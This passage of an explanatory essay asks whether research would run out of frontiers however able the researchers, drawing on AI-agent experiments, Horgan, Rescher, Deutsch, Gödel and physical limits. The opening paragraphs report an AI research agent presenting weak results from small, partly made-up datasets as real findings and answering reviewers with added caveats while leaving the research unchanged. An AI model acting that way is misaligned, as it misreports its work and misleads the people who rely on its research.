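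The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. Lack of originality doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The papers got 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, at least as high as any of their other marks on that scale. The directions the agent proposed also resembled those the human researchers had taken.

Its judgement was much worse. It tested its hypotheses on small datasets, some of them made up, and dropped the hypotheses when the results were poor. It presented these weak negative results as real findings. In both runs it abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half its budget for model use unspent. It also had to ask other AI systems to review its drafts. They found many of the faults that the authors later raised, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats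 instead of changing the research.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew they were grading an AI's work. They had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's software and saw nearly all the same failures. They haven't yet reported results for the stronger models released since.

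The contrast with Chen and colleagues' agents is still informative because those agents could use an automatic score to detect a failed method after half an hour, and the leaderboard to choose what to try next. The agents in the second experiment had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer and when to start again. They could generate reasonable ideas but couldn't identify which ones to keep working on.

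### Research taste

This kind of judgement is part of research taste. Anthropic uses the term for picking important problems, knowing which findings to believe and recognising when to abandon an approach, and says people are still better at it than AI. It also reports that its employees, working with its models, now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. If that is typical, AI research is limited more by the ability to pick the right ideas than by a shortage of them.

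Models may be acquiring some of this ability. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open problem, took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

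Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had gone wrong, so a model could win more than half of them without having better judgement than the person. On 127 other moments, when the person's next step was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If real work contained equal numbers of both kinds of moment, a model that won 64 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second would win about 42 per cent overall. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence, since it compares models on the same moments.

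Developers could turn such a test into a training reward. A company has records of thousands of research sessions and how they ended. A model could propose the next step at many points in each session and receive a reward when a judge who had seen the ending preferred its choice. This would teach it to avoid dead ends that take an afternoon to discover. But the records contain only the results of steps people took, so the judge would have to guess how the model's alternative would have turned out.

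It is harder to train an AI to choose a direction for a whole research programme. Suppose one way of choosing projects leads to a major advance 1 per cent of the time, and a better way 2 per cent. To tell them apart reliably, a developer would need to complete about 2,300 projects chosen each way. At $3,000 a project, as in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, they would cost about $14 million, which a large AI company can afford. But somebody would have to judge 4,600 papers, and many good directions would show no advantage after a week.

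AI developers can shorten the wait by testing ideas on small models, as Si and colleagues did when they rewarded ideas with the results of experiments. But the transformer's history shows that small tests might miss designs that do better at larger scale. For example, a new design might need twice as much computing as the best existing one at the test size, but its relative efficiency might grow as computing to the power s = 0.2. It would draw level at 32 times the test computing. A system trained on small experiments would learn to reject this design, even though it would be nearly eight times as efficient as the existing one at a million times the test size.

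Researchers can reduce this risk by testing each design at several sizes and extrapolating the trend, which costs more but takes far less time than waiting for somebody to build the full-sized model. The extrapolation can still be wrong, as it was in 2020 when OpenAI used this kind of experiment to advise favouring larger models over more text. Gundlach and colleagues note that later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models tested, and nobody published the correction for two years.

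## Would research run out of frontiers however able the researchers?

Good research judgement helps only while there is something left to find. The eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange is supposed to have called Isaac Newton the most fortunate of geniuses, because "we cannot find more than once a system of the world to establish". Today in Science History lists the remark among his sayings, but the quotation page *Joseph Louis Lagrange* traces it only to F. R. Moulton's 1906 astronomy textbook, so the wording may not be his.

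Einstein established a second system of the world when general relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity. Lagrange could not have known that Newton's theory was an approximation. His reasoning still works for a theory that is actually true, since it can be discovered only once.

### The argument that discovery ends

Horgan applied this reasoning to all of science in *The End of Science* (1996). Horgan (1997) summarises his case in *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, arguing that scientists have mapped physical reality from quarks to galaxies and worked out its history from the big bang to human beings. He thinks this account is essentially true and will still hold in a thousand years. He thinks researchers can fill in details and find applications, but doubts they will add anything as profound as quantum mechanics or natural selection.

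Horgan lists other limits, including stingy politicians and brains that evolved for breeding rather than for finding deep truths. AI might get round the limits of our brains. But he thinks the greatest barrier is science's past success, and a more able researcher can't get round that.

Some ambitious scientists turn to theories that nobody can test, which Horgan calls "ironic science". His main example is string theory, in which all matter consists of tiny vibrating strings. He writes that physicists would need a particle accelerator 1,000 light years around to observe the strings directly.

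The blog Why Evolution Is True replied in *John Horgan makes a strawman argument against "consilience"* (2021) that physicists have since learned about dark matter, dark energy and the Higgs boson. Dark energy is the strongest of these examples because it was a surprise. In 1998 two teams found that distant exploding stars were fainter than expected, which meant that the expansion of the universe was speeding up. The other two examples are weaker. Physicists had predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, so finding it confirmed an existing theory, and astronomers had evidence for dark matter long before Horgan's book.

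For Horgan, the more widely a fact applies in space and time, the more fundamental it is. By that definition dark energy is very fundamental, since it makes up about two-thirds of the energy in the universe. But physicists usually describe it by adding one constant to Einstein's equations, and they don't know what dark energy is. The discovery shows that Horgan's map had a large gap, but not that anybody will be able to fill it. Such discoveries haven't persuaded him. Ten years after the book, he maintained in *The Final Frontier* that the limits of science were more visible than ever.

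People have also declared physics nearly complete before. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that physicists had probably established most of the great principles and should look for future discoveries "in the sixth place of decimals". Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year, and quantum theory and relativity followed within about a decade.

Horgan answers that physicists of the time didn't all think their work was finished, since they were still arguing about whether atoms exist. He adds, rightly, that a century of rapid progress is a poor reason to expect progress for ever. Michelson's mistake shows that even an excellent physicist can't reliably tell when physics is complete, but not that physics is endless. Even if the number of great discoveries were finite, every announcement of the end would be wrong until the last one had been made.

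### Paying more for each discovery

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher thought that science could always go further, but that doing so would take more and more resources. His *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (1996) compares research to exploration. Scientists explore ranges of temperature, pressure and energy instead of places, and they began with what they could observe with their unaided senses. Each generation of instruments gives them access to more extreme conditions. Once they have made the main discoveries there, they need another generation, typically about ten times as powerful.

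Suppose each generation of instruments also costs ten times as much as the one before, and a field starts with a budget of $1 billion a year. The table shows when the field would finish paying for each generation.

| Generation | Cost | Year paid off, fixed budget | Year paid off, budget growing 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | $10 billion | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | $100 billion | 111 | 39 |
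| 4 | $1 trillion | 1,111 | 83 |
| 5 | $10 trillion | 11,111 | 130 |

Progress never stops on a fixed budget, but it soon becomes too slow to notice. If the budget grows exponentially, a new generation arrives about every 47 years, but only for as long as that growth continues. Rescher concludes in *Priceless Knowledge?* that the limits of natural science are economic rather than theoretical.

He does mention physical barriers, such as absolute zero and the speed of light, but the speed of light is less of an obstacle than it seems. Protons in the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva already travel only about 3 metres per second slower than light. Doubling their energy would make them just 2 metres per second faster, but it would let physicists look for much heavier particles. Size and cost prevent physicists from building such a machine.

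The idea that progress follows the logarithm of resources came from historical data. Cotton-Barratt, who has studied how to set research priorities, explains that Rescher saw first-rate discoveries accumulating at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. He deduced that:

progress = constant × log(resources)

Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with medicine. If research funding grows by 3 per cent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3 per cent increase in funding adds about 0.6 months. Doubling the funding adds about 14 months, and multiplying it by a thousand adds about 12 years. On these figures, even an enormous number of AI researchers would not bring immortality, though most people would value 12 more healthy years.

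Some evidence supports the logarithmic rule. Gros, in *Pushing the Complexity Barrier*, points to weather forecasting and to life expectancy, which has risen only linearly over 170 years. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* tested the rule on publication data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics and largely confirmed it, except in each discipline's early phase, when results grew with the square root of effort. A hundredfold increase in effort brings ten times as many results under the square-root rule, but under the logarithmic rule it adds only as much as the previous hundredfold increase did. If young fields do behave differently, opening one is worth far more than adding researchers to an old one.

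But these results depend on how researchers measure progress. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of a later book by Rescher objects to his use of citations to estimate an idea's importance, because a rarely used tool may be the only one that can do its job. The reviewer also doubts that knowledge must keep getting more complex, since a new concept can remove old complications, as oxygen did for chemistry.

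Instruments can also become cheaper. The Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion, and laboratories can now read a person's genome for less than $1,000. Some discoveries need no new instrument. When Einstein had his idea about the falling man, physicists already knew that everything falls at the same rate. Rescher's argument is therefore most convincing for fields like particle physics, where researchers can test their theories only under more extreme conditions, and it hardly applies to mathematics.

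### Do good explanations always raise new problems?

David Deutsch, the physicist whom Altman asked about quantum gravity, expects discovery to continue without limit. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that any physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable by someone who knows how. If a change were allowed but always out of reach, the reason would itself be a law of nature. He concludes that people can solve any problem the laws allow them to solve by learning more.

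Deutsch also thinks that every solution creates new problems. For example, Newton explained the orbits of the planets but left physicists to wonder why inertial and gravitational mass are equal. General relativity explained that but predicts that matter inside a black hole collapses to infinite density, which physicists take as a sign that the theory fails there.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher (1928—)*, Rescher held that questions never end because each answer supplies the starting point for at least one more. Even Horgan accepts that answers raise questions, but he thinks the ones we can answer mostly concern details, such as exactly when our ancestors began to walk upright. He thinks no observation can answer the deep ones, such as why the big bang happened.

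So the disagreement is about whether the answerable questions will stay important. Deutsch's argument doesn't settle this, because a civilisation could go on solving problems forever while each one mattered less than the last. The argument also leaves open how long a solution will take. A machine 1,000 light years in circumference may break no law of physics, but nobody will build one soon.

Deutsch believes that people can understand anything that can be explained, given enough time and memory. If he is right, AI would make discoveries sooner than we would, but we could eventually understand all of them. Horgan is less confident about what the human brain can understand, so on his view a different kind of mind might have more left to discover than we do.

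### What incompleteness shows

In mathematics, we can prove that some questions will always remain. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no fixed list of axioms can settle every question about whole numbers. This holds for any consistent list that a computer could write out and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic.

Gödel constructed a statement, usually called G, that amounts to "G has no proof from these axioms". Suppose the axioms lead only to true conclusions. If somebody could prove G from these axioms, G would be false, and the axioms would have led to a false conclusion. So nobody can prove G from them, which means G is true. Nobody can prove the opposite of G from them either, because it is false. Mathematicians can add G to their axioms, but the longer list will have an unprovable statement of its own.

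AI systems face the same limit. A computer that worked out everything that follows from one list of axioms would still miss some truths. To go further, somebody has to choose a new axiom, and mathematicians can't settle that choice with a proof from the old ones.

This doesn't show that mathematicians will never run out of important results. There are infinitely many multiplications that nobody has done, but we don't think of them as a frontier. G itself is of little interest apart from its role in the theorem. A few more natural questions are also undecidable. The usual axioms can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, for example, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. But most of the famous problems solved so far didn't need new axioms. Grigori Perelman used only the usual ones to prove the Poincaré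 conjecture, a Millennium problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces.

Incompleteness also doesn't imply that there will always be more laws of physics. Physicists might one day know every basic law and still be unable to work out many of the consequences.

### How far technology could go

Technology depends largely on those consequences. Horgan reports that some scientists compare nature to chess, which has simple rules but a practically unlimited number of possible games. On this view, researchers could keep inventing new materials, organisms and machines even if they never found another law. Horgan sees some truth in this, but thinks applied science is approaching its limits too.

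In 1997 his examples were nuclear fusion, ageing and cancer. Fusion still doesn't supply electricity commercially, and nobody has stopped people from ageing. But while he wrote that cancer death rates had been roughly flat for 50 years, the age-adjusted US rate has since fallen by about a third from its 1991 peak. Much of that decline came from less smoking and earlier detection as well as better drugs, so people made a lot of progress without a revolution in biology.

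The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a civilisation technologically mature when it has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly have. Inventors could still make small improvements or new designs, but they would have few important new capabilities left to develop. Bostrom thinks a civilisation will eventually reach this state if it survives and doesn't effectively stop doing research.

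For some technologies, we can calculate how far away that is. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, uses about 700 watts and can do roughly 10^15 simple calculations a second, so each one takes about 7 × 10^−13 joules. That is about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, but a calculation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would reach the limit in about 36 years.

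Ordinary silicon chips probably can't get that far. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that these chips could become only about 200 times as efficient as the processors of that year, partly because of the energy lost in their wiring. To go further, engineers would need a different kind of chip, just as they once needed a different kind of aircraft engine. Even Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle work while erasing almost nothing, though nobody has built a practical one that does.

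Other technologies have much less room to improve. Carnot's work on heat engines implies that an engine running between about 1,870 and 300 kelvins can turn at most 84 per cent of its heat into work. The best gas-fired power stations run at about those temperatures and convert around 64 per cent. No designer could raise their efficiency by as much as a third without running them hotter.

### Experiments that thinking can't hurry

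Researchers may also know exactly what to test and still have to wait for the result. At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists look for rare events by recording enormous numbers of collisions. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of collisions, so halving it takes four times as much data. AI may help a lot with getting more information out of each collision, but it can't make rare events happen more often. A particle moving at nearly the speed of light would take a thousand years to go once round Horgan's imaginary accelerator.

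Doctors can sometimes shorten a trial by measuring an early sign of success instead of waiting to see who lives longer, but the early sign can mislead them. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were associated with sudden death. Researchers discovered the harm only by waiting to see how many patients died in a large American trial, which tested two of the drugs in patients whose heartbeats they had steadied. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

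Astronomers can't set up most of the events they study. A star explodes in our galaxy perhaps once or twice a century, and people last saw one with the naked eye in 1604. Sometimes astronomers can watch more objects instead of waiting longer, as they did when they discovered dark energy by searching many distant galaxies for exploding stars. But this doesn't work for studying one particular object. Horgan calculates that a spacecraft travelling at a million miles an hour would still need 3,000 years to reach Alpha Centauri.

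With enough money, researchers can run a thousand five-year trials at once. But if each trial depends on the result of the one before, only twenty fit in a century. Unlimited AI researchers would speed up fields where experiments can run in parallel much more than fields where each step has to wait for the last. These researchers could also look for simulations that make some of the steps unnecessary.

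### The danger of getting stuck

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill considers what would happen if progress stopped for a long time. According to a review in *The Philosopher*, he uses the Islamic Golden Age to illustrate the cost of stagnation. Scholars in Baghdad and elsewhere led the world in mathematics, medicine and optics for centuries, but their progress eventually slowed. MacAskill worries that this could happen to the whole world, because ideas are getting harder to find and populations may soon start to shrink.

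He thinks stagnation might well be temporary, since a single culture that began to innovate again could restart growth. But a small chance of a very long plateau has a large effect on the average. He gives the example of a 90 per cent chance that stagnation lasts a couple of centuries and a 10 per cent chance that it lasts 10,000 years. The expected length is then:

0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years

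His main concern is when progress would stop. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall if she stops halfway. If progress had stopped in the 1920s, people would have had to keep burning fossil fuels, without solar panels or nuclear power to replace them. If it stops after people learn to engineer dangerous viruses but before they learn to defend against them, every year brings another chance of disaster.

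With a constant yearly risk r, the chance of surviving for t years is:

chance of survival = (1 − r)^t

If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* give a conservative estimate that the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps 500 million years, so a disaster during the plateau could destroy nearly all of the human future.

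One reply is that the risk needn't stay constant, because people can make the same technology safer through treaties, inspections and better institutions. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today, much more because of politics than because of new inventions. But a society that isn't growing may find it harder to cooperate, because one group can gain only if another loses.

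Others argue that slower progress would be safer, because new technology creates the danger and researchers need time to prepare for it. Bostrom distinguishes between two kinds of risk. A state risk lasts for as long as we stay in a dangerous situation, such as a world with nuclear weapons and poor defences, so moving faster reduces it. A step risk comes from a single change, such as building the first AI system more capable than any person, and moving more carefully can reduce it.

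Suppose a new technology would end a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, but introducing it now carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If 20 years of safety research would halve the risk from introducing it to 5 per cent, waiting is worthwhile, because the total risk falls to about 7 per cent. But waiting 200 years would be worse than going ahead now, because the state risk alone would add up to about 18 per cent, even if the technology had become completely safe by then. So MacAskill can be right about a plateau of many centuries, and those who want to slow down for a decade or two can also be right. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how large the risks are and whether people use the extra time for safety research, and nobody has good figures for either.

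MacAskill has become much less focused on stagnation. He later told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that he had changed his view on AI timelines. He now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and of very rapid technological change soon afterwards.

Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, because most of what people could have achieved would be lost. But if progress stopped near maturity, people would already have most of the medicine, energy and protection that physics allows. They might still misuse that power, but they wouldn't need another invention to save them.

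The two plateaus could look the same to people living through them, since discoveries would be rare in both. We could tell them apart by comparing existing technology with its physical limits, as we did for chips and power stations. If chips stopped improving while they still used thousands of times the minimum energy, we would know that physical limits hadn't stopped them.
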